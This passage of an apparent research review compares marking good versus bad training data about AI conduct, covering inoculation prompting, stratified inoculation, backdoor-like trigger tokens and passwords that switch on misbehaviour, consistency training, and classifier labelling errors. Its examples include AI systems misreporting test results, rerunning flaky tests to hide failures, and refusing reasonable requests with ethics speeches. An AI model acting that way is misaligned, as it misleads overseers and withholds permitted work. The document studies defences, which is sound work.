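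### Getting the tag into the input

An attacker can use a bad tag only by putting it where the model will respond to it. Lee and colleagues tested this with the token they had used to mark hazardous biology. Their 14-billion-parameter model did not refuse fewer dangerous questions when a user typed the token into the question. It refused 88.8% with the token and 86.3% without it.

The token's position explains this. In the fine-tuning data, the token came at the start of the model's answer, where only the provider's software can write in deployment, and it does bring out hazardous answers there. In a question, it may instead suggest that the subject is hazardous, which would be a reason to refuse, because it preceded hazardous sentences in the earlier training documents. When the researchers removed the token from the tokenizer, so that the typed characters split into ordinary pieces, refusals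 rose to 97.3%.

This is good evidence that a provider can stop users from activating a bad switch by typing its name. The evidence is based only on refusals in one model, however, and Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights and could put the token anywhere. The result is also partly due to the training, which included plain refusals of the same questions without the token. It is less reassuring about a tag written as a plain-English system prompt, because customers often write their own system prompts and may accidentally use similar words.

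O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that a new token would avoid this problem, because no ordinary prompt would contain it. They tested their midtrained model under three system prompts that left out the token but named a mode with a related meaning. On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.21 under a neutral prompt. On the broader tests, the rate was 0.27 to 0.37, compared with 0.17 under the neutral prompt.

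The worst of the three cues eliminated all of the midtraining's benefit on the familiar questions and most of it on the broader ones. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the prompts produced almost no bad behaviour, so they weren't simply requests for it. Although all the dangerous examples had carried the token, the misbehaviour also became associated with the surrounding words.

A tag that marks bad data can be hard to switch on if it sits in a protected position and the model has also been trained on good answers without it. A tag in a system prompt is much easier to switch on by accident when the model was trained only on bad examples.

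### The case against the good tag

The reply to the argument about concentration is that a good tag can be lost without anyone intending it, through bugs, customers' own system prompts or later fine-tuning. A provider can also search every input for a bad tag and delete it, but a missing good tag leaves nothing in the text for a filter to catch.

The finding about position helps here too. If the provider's software writes the good tag at the start of each answer, a customer can't leave it out by replacing the system prompt, and a user can't delete it. When one company serves the model, the tag would then be missing mostly because of that company's own mistakes. Omission remains a problem for released weights. With those, a bad tag protects careless users but gives malicious ones a ready-made way to bring out misbehaviour. They could also fine-tune the model to misbehave, so the tag mainly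 saves them time and expense.

Hardly anyone has measured how much leaving out the good tag worsens a model's conduct. The closest evidence is a common-sense test by Gao and colleagues, in which leaving out the helpful web address lowered performance almost as much as using the worst one. If conduct worked the same way, leaving out the good tag would be nearly as bad as using the bad one. But the test measures ability, and the addresses had marked where a text came from, not whether anyone in it behaved well.

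A tag that marks good data could also be dangerous, because a user might bring out the opposite behaviour by telling the model to be the reverse of whatever the tag describes. The model needs some idea of exemplary conduct to use the tag at all, and learning that idea may also teach it the opposite.

The training data gives this worry only limited support. Under a strict good tag, the untagged text is mostly ordinary, so a model that treats negating the tag as removing it would go back to misbehaving 12.5% of the time. To misbehave more often, it would have to infer on its own that the opposite of exemplary is malicious. Under the looser tag, where all the untagged text is bad, either negating or omitting the tag would lead directly to misbehaviour.

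The available evidence on negation comes from bad tags. In O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a system prompt that negated quarantine mode often still raised misalignment, though the size of the effect varied widely between runs. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought out the Hitler persona. In these cases, the models responded more to the mention of the tag than to the meaning of the sentence. If good tags work the same way, a negated good tag might still bring out good conduct, which would reduce the worry. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues tested a good tag.

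### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train mark-good and mark-bad models on the same data and compare them. Almost all measurements of a switch that is turned on concern bad tags, mostly system prompts in fine-tuning. Bad tags therefore look worse partly because researchers have looked for their failures. The evidence supports concentration as a real risk for a narrow, vaguely defined bad tag, but it also shows that a well-described one can leave a model safer than no tag would. For good tags, the low rate when the tag is omitted is still a prediction from the proportions of the data.

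A direct test would need one corpus, one set of labels and at least three models: one trained with only the bad text tagged, one with only the exemplary text tagged, and one with no tags. The researchers would test each model with its tag present and absent, with the tag typed into the user's message, and with prompts that share some feature with the bad text. The untagged model is needed because the bad tag adds to the danger only if it brings out more misbehaviour than the cues a model would learn from untagged training. The corpus should also contain misbehaviour and good conduct in the same situations. Otherwise a feature such as code could switch the behaviour in all three models, and comparing them would reveal little about the tags.

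## Using both marks, and weakening the switch

Korbak and colleagues tagged both good and bad text in the same training run, but they still generated text under the good tag. A newer method marks both kinds of example during fine-tuning and needs neither mark in deployment.

### Stratified inoculation prompting

Ordinary inoculation prompting puts the same request for the flaw before every training example, so nothing in the data shows where the flaw should stop. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) attributes two problems to this gap. The flaw returns under similar prompts, and the model loses wanted traits when the request is gone.

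Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, has four steps:

1. Select a small set of examples that almost certainly lack the flaw. In the main experiments, these clean examples made up 5% of the data, or about 250 out of 5,000.
2. Put varied prompts before them, none of which requests the flaw.
3. Repeat the clean examples, with prompts that change between repetitions, until they fill a quarter of the training run.
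4. Put the prompt that requests the flaw before everything else, including doubtful examples.

For a dataset of bad financial advice, the requesting prompt was "You give reckless financial advice." The prompts for clean examples were of four kinds, in about equal numbers. Some were neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant." Some stated an unrelated fact, such as that honey keeps for a very long time. Some asked for the opposite of the flaw, as in "You provide careful, responsible financial guidance." The rest quoted the requesting prompt and told the model not to follow it. This is a form of two-sided marking, but the good data has no fixed mark for the model to depend on.

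Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of six setups combined a trait they wanted the model to learn with one they didn't. Every request had a mixed answer with both traits and a clean answer with only the wanted one. In one example, a user asks where to keep $5,000 of emergency savings. The mixed answer recommends leveraged funds, and the clean answer recommends an insured savings account. Both use dense financial jargon, the wanted trait.

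They measured *leakage*, which is how strongly the unwanted trait appears, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The score averages six kinds of prompt, including no prompt at all and near misses such as "You give thorough financial advice." The table compares the two kinds of inoculation with training on clean answers alone:

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | 250 clean examples, repeated | About 5,000 clean examples |
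|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 21.2 |
| French / capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| Financial jargon / reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

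Stratified inoculation leaked less than ordinary inoculation in all six setups. Under a standard prompt, it also kept more of the wanted trait in five of them, though two of those differences could be noise. The score for French, for example, rose from 52.9 to 71.2. In the sixth setup, the score for financial jargon fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

Emergent misalignment also fell. On questions unrelated to the training data, the rate of harmful answers dropped from 28.5% to 12.6% for the financial model, from 11.0% to 2.1% for the sports model and from 29.3% to 10.6% for the medical model. The financial figures are the least reliable, because the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the stratified model's answers, mostly for incoherence.

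They also tried the method on one of Dubiński and colleagues' trivia datasets. Ordinary inoculation already left less than 1% of answers misaligned there, so there was almost no room for improvement.

### Whether the flawed examples are worth keeping

Given the last two columns of the table, it is unclear why a developer who can find 250 clean examples should train on marked bad text rather than train on the clean examples and discard the rest.

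After one pass over the 250 examples, the models learned only 56% as much of the wanted traits, on average, as models trained on the full set of clean answers, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. Repeating the examples about 20 times raised the 56% to 91%, with less leakage than stratified inoculation in every setup.

The repetition badly damaged the financial model. The researchers had to exclude 287 of its 600 answers as corrupted or unreadable, so its low leakage is hard to trust. The sports model stayed coherent but learned much less of its wanted trait (66.2, compared with 83.0 for stratified inoculation). In the other four setups, the two methods scored within three points of each other on the wanted trait.

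Including the flawed data clearly helped in only two of the six setups. It might help more when the wanted trait is hard to learn. A model can learn French or a habit of introducing itself from a few hundred examples, but probably not the skill to diagnose difficult bugs. If most of the examples of that skill also contain lies about test results, discarding them would do much more harm.

### What the prompts on the clean side add

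Stratified inoculation changes two things at once, since it gives clean examples their own prompts and repeats them. To isolate the prompts, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained on identical examples, each used once, and changed only what came before the clean 5%. These are the leakage scores:

| Unwanted trait | Request on every example | One neutral prompt on clean examples | Varied prompts on clean examples |
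|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Capital letters | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 |
| Reckless financial advice | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 |

For reckless financial advice, changing the prompts on one example in 20 cut leakage from 80.5 to 44.7. The bad examples and their prompt stayed the same, so the drop came entirely from marking the clean examples differently.

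There were exceptions. Poetic style leaked more with either kind of clean prompt than with the request on everything. For medical advice, varied prompts did no better than a single neutral one. The wanted trait didn't always benefit either. With varied prompts, the score for historical context fell from 78.7 to 73.4, though that difference may be noise.

Repetition explains only part of the advantage. When the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but kept the request on all of them, the models still leaked more and kept less of the wanted trait than under the stratified method.

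The clean prompts closest to the request were the most useful. Leaving out the prompts that rejected the request raised leakage by 2.0 points, and leaving out those that asked for the opposite raised it by 1.5. Dropping the neutral or unrelated prompts had no clear effect. This fits the trouble O'Brien and colleagues had with negated quarantine prompts. A model that was never trained on good behaviour under such a prompt is unlikely to treat it differently from the original prompt. Kwon and colleagues propose using similarity in the model's activations to find risky prompts for testing, and a developer could perhaps use the same measure to choose prompts for the clean examples.

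The content of the clean examples matters as much as their prompts. In one version of the French experiment, nine-tenths of the training data was French in capital letters with the request in the prompt, and the clean tenth was ordinary answers that were not in French. Without the request, the model scored about 2 out of 100 for French, the same as before fine-tuning. It scored between 61 and 69 when the clean answers were in French, even if they came from a different dataset or were solutions to maths problems.

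In the main experiments, ordinary inoculation with no clean examples scored 53 for French. Adding clean examples that lacked this wanted trait therefore seems to have taught the model to treat French, like the capitals, as part of the request. If a developer's clean examples of AI conduct are honest but unskilled, the model could learn to show skill only when given the bad prompt.

These results all come from fine-tuning on data with exactly two traits and a clean version of every answer, which a real dataset wouldn't offer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also started with reliable labels. They tested the method separately with deliberate labelling errors, and one of the two kinds of error did much more damage than the other.

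### Combining inoculation with good untagged text

Another way to use both kinds of data is to mark only the bad text and add good text without a mark. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for this combination in two models with curated pretraining data and one with unfiltered data. Without inoculation, their rates of emergent misalignment after fine-tuning were between 6.6% and 7.3%. With the strongest inoculation prompt, the rates were 0.2% or 0.3%.

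Without inoculation, the curated models did about as badly as the unfiltered one, so inoculation accounts for nearly all of the reduction. These figures therefore don't show the two methods reinforcing each other. The good text is still worth adding because it gives a better default before fine-tuning.

Inoculation also reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present in the test. If the models had learned to misbehave only when the prompt was present, restoring it should have removed the protection. So, at least in these models, inoculation seems to have reduced how much misbehaviour they learned.

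### Diluting the bad prompt

Stratified inoculation narrows the range of prompts that bring out the flaw, but the original training prompt still does. The French model scored 90.6 for capital letters under that exact prompt and only 14.0 under other requests for capitals.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this switch with what they call backdoor dilution. They replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the flawed answers under the request with their clean counterparts and left the rest of the training data unchanged. This weakened the unwanted trait under the request roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers. With half the answers clean, about half of the effect remained.

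This is close to what proportional imitation predicts. In the example of 1,000 texts, lowering the misbehaviour rate under the bad tag from 100% to 50% would take 100 acceptable texts, and lowering it to 25% would take 300. Each halving of the rate doubles the total amount of text under the tag, so dilution requires a lot of acceptable text long before the switch is harmless.

Dilution did little harm elsewhere in these experiments. The models kept their wanted traits, and average leakage under other prompts stayed the same or fell slightly. Its effect on the financial model's leakage was unclear, because the scores varied a lot between runs.

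The method does require more clean answers, which a developer could add to the clean side instead. But once the clean side has enough text, extra answers might do more good under the bad prompt. With only 5% distinct clean examples, repeated to fill a quarter of training, leakage was about as low as when half of all the examples were clean and none were repeated.

The clean answers can also be paired with rewordings of the request for the flaw. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report trying this in a shorter write-up of the same work. It sharply reduced the flaw under new requests for it, but the exact training prompt still elicited the flaw as well as before. To weaken a particular string, a developer has to pair clean answers with that string.

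To let some users keep access to the flaw, Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a one-word password to the request in flawed examples. Clean examples used the same request with a wrong password or none. The medical model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 71.0% of the time with the right password, and at most 14.6% of the time with a wrong one or none. A provider could therefore block most of these answers by deleting the password from users' input.

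Another approach, described in the 2026 paper *Inoculation Adapters*, leaves no trigger in the text. It replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. Developers first train one adapter to produce the flaw. They then freeze it while a second adapter learns from the flawed data, and deploy the model with only the second. In one of the paper's setups, ordinary inoculation created new triggers among prompts that shared its structure or keywords. The adapter method leaked less overall, though in another setup both methods may have slightly strengthened a habit that the model already had under prompts on the same subject. Users can't attach the first adapter through a prompt, and a developer who releases the model's weights can withhold it.

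### Training the switch away

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the switch after inoculation. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a question the same way whether or not something is added to the prompt. Here, the addition was the inoculation prompt.

They began with inoculated versions of three open models, trained on dangerous sports advice, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. They asked each model about 200 questions without the inoculation prompt. Then they put the prompt back in front of the same questions and fine-tuned the model for one pass to give the answers it had given without the prompt. The training targets are the model's own answers, so nobody has to write good ones.

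In a post about the work, Gautam and Shah report that the models almost never gave misaligned answers without the inoculation prompt, but that those trained on sports advice did so 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. Consistency training reduced that rate by 96% to 100%. The results were similar on the other two datasets. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced the misalignment only partly, so further training alone doesn't explain the effect.

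The rates before consistency training count against the earlier suggestion that a bad tag is safe if it describes the flaw precisely. The sports prompt described the flaw exactly and called the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant" outside sports. Yet the models gave misaligned answers to about a third of the general test questions.

The repair carried over to prompts that the models hadn't seen in training. Gautam and Shah tried 17 of them, including paraphrases and personas such as a sports professional advising a friend without disclaimers. For the sports models, no paraphrase or persona produced more than 3% misaligned answers. Except for the prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant, no prompt produced more than 4% for the medical models or 2% for the financial models. The test has only eight questions, with five answers each, so it could easily miss misbehaviour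 at a rate of a few percent.

Consistency training copies whatever the model does without the prompt, including any faults. Gautam and colleagues warn that it can entrench misalignment if developers choose the wrong behaviour to copy. It can also have side effects. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. The model then adopted harmful historical personas more readily when facts about the persona came after the question, and its alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Ordinary instruction training accounted for about a third of that drop.

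### What is left for the tag to do

If a model behaves the same with and without the bad tag, the tag no longer controls anything in deployment. It has still served its main purpose, which was to let the model learn from flawed data without adopting the flaw by default, and removing the switch afterwards doesn't undo this benefit.

A developer may have reasons to keep the switch. Safety researchers might want a model that misbehaves on demand so they can test monitoring tools, and a provider might give approved biologists access to hazardous knowledge through a token like the one Lee and colleagues trained. Gautam and Shah likewise treat removing the switch as a choice that depends on how the model will be used.

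The order of training also matters. After consistency training, the prompt no longer makes flawed answers likely. By Tan and colleagues' account, it should then no longer protect the model if the developer trains it on more flawed data. The developer would need to do consistency training last or use a new prompt for each round.

It isn't clear how robust the repair is. It takes only a single pass over about 200 examples, so someone with the weights might reverse it with a little more fine-tuning. The repaired switches also came from fine-tuning. If a tag preceded misbehaviour throughout pretraining, its effect might take much more training to remove, and nobody seems to have tried.

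The same method should work for the mark-good scheme with the two contexts swapped. A developer could collect a model's answers with the good tag present, then train the model to give those answers without it. None of these experiments did this. If it worked, losing the good tag would do much less harm, but any bad behavior the model had learned from wrongly tagged examples would spread to untagged input as well.

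## How labelling errors affect each scheme

The earlier figures for the 1,000 texts about AI conduct assumed that the classifier gets every label right. Real classifiers make mistakes, and the same mistake can do serious damage under one scheme and almost none under the other.

### Two kinds of error

The usual names for classifier errors are confusing here because the tag means opposite things in the two schemes. A false positive is a text that wrongly gets the tag. Under mark-good, this can be misbehaviour with the tag that the deployed model always sees, whereas under mark-bad it is acceptable text with a tag that the deployed model should never see.

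Labelling errors are clearer when named by where the text ends up. *Contamination* is text showing misbehaviour that errors put in the deployment context, and *lost good text* is acceptable text that they keep out of it.

| Error | Under mark-good | Under mark-bad |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Misbehaving text gets the tag (false positive) | Misbehaving text escapes the tag (false negative) |
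| Lost good text | Exemplary text misses the tag (false negative) | Acceptable text gets the tag (false positive) |

Mislabelled good text stays in the training data, so the model still learns facts and skills from it. But because the tag is wrongly present or missing, the text does less to teach the model how to behave in deployment.

### The share of misbehaviour in each tag state

Let b be the share of texts that show misbehaviour, e the share that are exemplary and o the share that are ordinary. A classifier's recall is the share of its target texts that it tags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other texts that it tags.

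A mark-good classifier has a recall r on exemplary text and two false-alarm rates, f₁ on ordinary text and f₂ on misbehaving text. The share of texts that get the tag, g, and the share of misbehaviour in each state are then:

g = r · e + f₁ · o + f₂ · b

misbehaviour with the tag = f₂ · b / g

misbehaviour without the tag = (1 − f₂) · b / (1 − g)

A mark-bad classifier has a recall R on misbehaving text and a false-alarm rate f on everything else. With m as the share of texts that get the tag:

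m = R · b + f · (1 − b)

misbehaviour without the tag = (1 − R) · b / (1 − m)

misbehaviour with the tag = R · b / m

In the example, 200 texts are exemplary, 700 are ordinary and 100 show misbehaviour. Suppose the mark-good classifier correctly tags 90% of the exemplary texts, but wrongly tags 5% of the ordinary texts and 2% of those that show misbehaviour. It tags 180 + 35 + 2 = 217 texts. Suppose the mark-bad classifier correctly tags 90% of the texts that show misbehaviour, but wrongly tags 5% of the rest. It tags 90 + 45 = 135 texts and leaves 865 untagged.

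| Scheme and tag state | Texts | Misbehaving | Share | Share with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-good, tagged (deployed) | 217 | 2 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Mark-good, untagged | 783 | 98 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Mark-bad, untagged (deployed) | 865 | 10 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Mark-bad, tagged | 135 | 90 | 67% | 100% |

The two deployment contexts are almost equally contaminated, but only because the mark-good classifier lets through 2% of misbehaving texts, while the mark-bad classifier lets through 10%. If the mark-good classifier also let through 10%, 10 of its 225 tagged texts would misbehave, or 4.4%. The tagged pool is about a quarter the size of the untagged pool under mark-bad, so each misbehaving text let through raises the contamination rate about four times as much.

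The lower rate is still a reasonable assumption for a strict good tag. Misbehaviour contaminates the deployment context under mark-good only if the classifier mistakes it for exemplary conduct. That is a bigger mistake than taking it for acceptable conduct, which is enough under mark-bad, because ordinary texts lie between misbehaviour and exemplary conduct. When a mark-good classifier is unsure about a text, the text is usually ordinary. The 35 ordinary texts tagged by mistake dilute the tagged pool, which is 83% exemplary, but they don't teach misbehaviour.

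Marking good data loses its tolerance for doubtful labels if the good tag only means "acceptable", because the developer then has to draw the same line as under mark-bad, between misbehaviour and everything else. With the classifier from the mark-bad example, the good tag would go on exactly the 865 texts that mark-bad leaves untagged, and 1.2% of them would show misbehaviour.

False alarms under mark-bad put 45 acceptable texts under the bad tag. This has the useful side effect of weakening the switch, because it lowers the misbehaviour rate under that tag from 100% to 67%.

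### When misbehaviour is rare

In the example, one text in ten shows misbehaviour. In a pretraining corpus, AI misconduct would be much rarer. Suppose 100 texts in 100,000 show misbehaviour, and the mark-bad classifier has the same error rates as before. It tags 90 of those 100, but it also tags 5% of the other 99,900 texts, which is 4,995. Only 1.8% of the tagged texts show misbehaviour.

The default still improves, because only ten of the 94,915 untagged texts contain misbehaviour, or about 0.01%, compared with 0.1% of the whole corpus. But the tag now means something closer to "this text resembles misbehaviour" than "misbehaviour follows", and the model will learn whatever the 4,995 false alarms have in common. If the classifier flags mentions of failing tests and deleted files, the tag will mostly predict ordinary stories about software maintenance.

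A tag this diluted only weakly triggers misbehaviour, which is good for safety, but it also gives weak protection. According to Tan and colleagues, an inoculation prompt works by making the bad text unsurprising to the model. If misbehaviour follows the tag only 1.8% of the time, it remains surprising, and each bad example changes the model almost as much as it would without a tag. Some of that change can carry over to untagged input.

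To bring the share of bad texts under the tag back to 67%, the classifier could wrongly tag only 45 of the 99,900 acceptable texts. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.045%, less than a hundredth of the 5% in the example.

A strict good tag has a similar problem if exemplary text is rare. With 200 exemplary and 100 misbehaving texts in 100,000, the mark-good classifier from the example would tag 180 exemplary texts, 4,985 ordinary ones and 2 misbehaving ones. Contamination would be only 0.04%, but just 3.5% of the tagged texts would be exemplary. The model would therefore behave ordinarily under a tag meant to produce exemplary behaviour. This is another reason for a mark-good developer to write the exemplary texts, or tag text by its source, instead of searching the web for exemplary texts.

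### Putting errors in on purpose

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested both kinds of error in stratified inoculation, the two-sided method that puts a small clean set under varied prompts and everything else under a prompt requesting the flaw. The clean set had 250 distinct answers, each repeated five times, and filled about 1,250 of some 5,000 training positions. The researchers changed only the answers, keeping every question and prompt the same. They simulated contamination by replacing answers in the clean set with flawed ones, and acceptable text under a bad tag by replacing flawed answers in the rest of the data with clean ones.

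With no errors, the leakage score averaged 22.4 out of 100 over the six setups. The table shows how much each kind of error changed it:

| Share of answers swapped | Flawed answers in the clean set | Clean answers in the flagged set | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.3 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| 25% | +21.4 | −1.5 | +15.4 |
| 50% | +36.5 | −2.3 | +29.7 |

Contamination of the clean set caused nearly all the damage. Ordinary inoculation averaged about 53 on the same six setups, so stratified inoculation had an advantage of roughly 30 points. Contaminating 5% of the clean set removed about a quarter of that advantage, and contaminating half of it made stratified inoculation worse than ordinary inoculation. At 50% contamination, leakage rose in every setup, by between 25 points (dangerous sports advice) and 46 points (reckless financial advice).

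Clean answers in the flagged set slightly reduced leakage, though the changes at 5% and 25% could be noise. The researchers used the same condition for backdoor dilution.

The percentages in the two columns have different denominators. Five percent of the clean set is only 12 distinct answers, repeated to fill about 60 training positions, while 50% of the flagged set is about 1,870 positions. The 60 contaminated positions moved the score about three times as far as the 1,870 harmless ones, in the opposite direction, so each had roughly a hundred times the effect. The first contaminated positions also seem to have mattered most. Going from 5% to 25% contamination added another 250 positions, and each of those raised leakage about half as much as each of the first 60.

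At the 50% rate, half of the answers on each side are flawed, so the prompts give the model no information about which kind of answer will follow. This explains the last column, where leakage reached 52.1, about what one would expect from a model that had learned to show the flaw half the time whatever the prompt.

This experiment is good evidence that contamination is the more harmful error, but it probably understates the harm of losing good text. When a real classifier wrongly flags an acceptable text, the deployment context loses that text. In the experiment, the clean set stayed the same while extra clean answers replaced flawed ones in the flagged set. The model therefore saw more good conduct in total, and the default lost none. Dymkiewicz and colleagues note that the balance between the two errors might change with the sizes of the two sets.

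The small clean set also resembles the tagged pool under mark-good more than the large untagged pool under mark-bad. A mark-good developer who has only 200 exemplary texts will probably repeat them, and will then repeat any bad text among them just as often. But the contamination in the worked example is about 1% under either scheme, well below the lowest rate in the experiment.

### What two threshold sweeps found

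A developer usually can't choose a classifier's two error rates separately, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Two teams trained models at several thresholds to see which worked best.

Korbak and colleagues tuned the settings for the good and bad tags in their 2023 experiment, and for the methods they compared with conditional training. They picked the settings that gave the best combination of low misalignment scores and predictions close to GPT-3's. For toxicity, they chose a strict limit of 0.00056. That limit probably kept some harmless sentences from getting the good tag, yet the model lost little general ability. If so, leaving some good text untagged can do little harm under mark-good, at least when the tag only has to teach a model what to avoid.

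The best threshold also depended on how the method treated text that failed it. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of bad text, worked best on toxicity with a looser threshold of 0.00078. This makes sense because training the model not to produce a harmless sentence does more harm than wrongly giving that sentence the bad tag. However, the difference was small, and both methods used the same threshold on the other two tasks.

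The sweep can't show what happens when the scorer is wrong, because Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to assign the tags and judge the results.

Lee and colleagues ran a sweep that is closer to mark-bad. They varied how many sentences in the hazardous biology collection got the token, while keeping the later fine-tuning on answers and refusals. They judged each model by a balance score, the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the original model's accuracy on hazardous questions was gone, and how much of its accuracy on ordinary virology questions remained. The score is high only when both shares are high, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

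The score peaked at 0.831 when the token marked 40.5% of the sentences, compared with 0.701 when it marked none. (A separate test of what appears to be the same unmarked condition gives 0.681.) Marking only 25% of the sentences gave a lower score than the peak because the model answered more of the hazardous questions correctly. The score was also lower when the token marked 86%, because it then covered harmless biology too, and the model lost accuracy on ordinary virology as it refused more questions.

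Losing good text did clear harm here but almost none in the experiment on stratified inoculation, probably because the two experiments were designed differently. In this experiment, each extra sentence marked with the token left one fewer sentence of ordinary biology unmarked, and the fine-tuning then taught the model to refuse questions on the marked subject.

The best threshold also depended on the fine-tuning data. In the multiple-choice version, all the hazardous questions scored at least 0.15, which was also the best threshold for marking sentences. In a version where the model wrote its own answers, nearly all the questions scored at least 0.05, which was again the best threshold and marked about 64.5% of the sentences. Lee and colleagues conclude that the marked text should cover the same range as the questions the model will later learn to refuse. For a bad-conduct tag, this suggests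 that a developer should first decide which behaviour the tag has to control and then set the threshold to include it, rather than reuse a threshold that worked for a different purpose.

### Noisy labels and the choice of threshold

The most detailed work on poor labels comes from filtering, where developers remove text labelled bad instead of tagging it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their classifier labelled individual tokens, and they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text.

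Researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. They measured how effective filtering was by how much extra computing power a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference when the rate was already high. The best classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a perfect one would perform.

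This agrees with the finding from stratified inoculation that the first contaminated examples do the most damage, but the cause may be different. A model needs only a few good explanations to learn a medical fact, whereas how often it misbehaves should depend more on the proportion of bad examples.

Rathi and Radford found that a developer filtering out medical text can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. This raises recall but lowers precision, the share of removed text that was really medical. An aggressive filter removes almost all the medical text and a large part of the rest, but a big enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Even so, the more aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

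Wrongly flagging good text should do less harm under mark-bad than under filtering. Filtering removes the text, whereas under mark-bad the model still trains on it and can still learn its grammar and facts. But the deployment context loses an example of acceptable conduct. This does no harm if the text is a repair manual and thousands of similar manuals remain untagged. It does more harm if the text is one of the few stories in which an AI system reports a failing test.

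The size of the labelled unit matters too. Rathi and Radford trained a large classifier on labels from a much weaker one. The large classifier outperformed the weaker one when both labelled single tokens, but did worse every time when both labelled whole documents. Token-level classifiers also lost little accuracy when each token's training label was copied from its sentence or document. So a developer with mediocre labels may do better to tag short passages than whole texts, even if people have only labelled whole texts.

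This may not fully apply to conduct. A reader can often tell from the surrounding words that a word is medical, but a report of a successful test may look honest until a log several pages later shows that the test never ran.

### Errors that follow a pattern

In both experiments with deliberate errors, the researchers assigned the wrong labels at random. Real classifiers make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. They may miss subtle flaws, for instance, or do badly on a particular subject, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues name both possibilities as limits of their test. Systematic errors can do much more harm than you would expect from the average error rates, and the harm differs between the two schemes.

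Under mark-bad, the danger is misconduct that the classifier doesn't recognise. Suppose the ten misbehaving texts that the classifier misses in the 1,000-text example all involve an unreliable test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In each, the AI system reruns the test until it passes and reports only the last run. In another 20 untagged texts involving such a test, the system reports every run. The overall default is still 1.2%, but when a prompt involves an unreliable test, the model misbehaves a third of the time.

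False alarms tend to occur in the same kind of text. Honest reports of unreliable tests also mention failures and reruns, so the classifier may well flag some of them. If it flags 5 of the 20, the rate rises to 40%. This is easy to miss in the average contamination figure, because 45 false alarms among 900 acceptable texts seem harmless.

The model also learns from the contrast between tagged and untagged text. If the tag covers crude misconduct, such as deleting a test, but never the rerun trick, the model learns to treat the trick as normal conduct. The deployed model would then avoid only the misconduct that the classifier can detect, and a developer who tested it with the same classifier would find almost no misconduct.

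Lee and colleagues based their hazard score on laboratory and clinical terms, so it could give a low score to a dangerous fact written in the vocabulary of patients and outbreaks, and a high score to harmless laboratory work. They acknowledge that the score could be improved. Rathi and Radford also worry that some highly influential text may pass a classifier because nothing in it looks relevant.

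Under mark-good, the danger is that conduct that only looks exemplary gets the good tag. An AI system might make a show of confessing to a trivial mistake while concealing a serious one, or refuse a reasonable request with a noble speech about ethics. If a text like this were tagged good, the developer would be training the deployed model to produce similar text. Because the set of good-tagged texts is small, each mislabelled text would have a larger effect.

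A stricter threshold may not remove misbehaving texts that look especially virtuous, because past a certain point it selects for whatever features the classifier scores highly. Suppose the developer raises the mark-good threshold until it passes only 100 exemplary texts, 7 ordinary ones, and possibly the two misbehaving texts already in the pool. If those two were marked good through random error, they would probably drop out, and contamination would fall close to zero. But if they were marked good because they look especially virtuous, both may stay, which would double contamination from 0.9% to 1.8%.

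Dearnaley's case for tagging assumed that a classifier only has to catch deceit by people who weren't trying to evade detection by it. Most web text fits this assumption, but the deceitful writers were often trying to fool human readers. A classifier that learned from human judgements may be fooled in the same way, which could affect both schemes.

### Which pattern is worse

When a developer sorts a large existing corpus, misconduct that the classifier misses seems to be the greater danger. Under mark-bad, a text enters the deployment context unless the classifier flags it, so any kind of misconduct that nobody thought of gets in. Under mark-good, an unusual text stays out unless something about it looks exemplary, and most misconduct doesn't. Far fewer tricks can therefore get past a strict good tag than past a bad tag.

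The mark-good pool is also easier to check. A person could read all 217 tagged texts in the example and remove the two bad ones. Under mark-bad, that person would have to read 865 texts to find ten bad ones, and nearly 95,000 to find ten in the corpus of 100,000.

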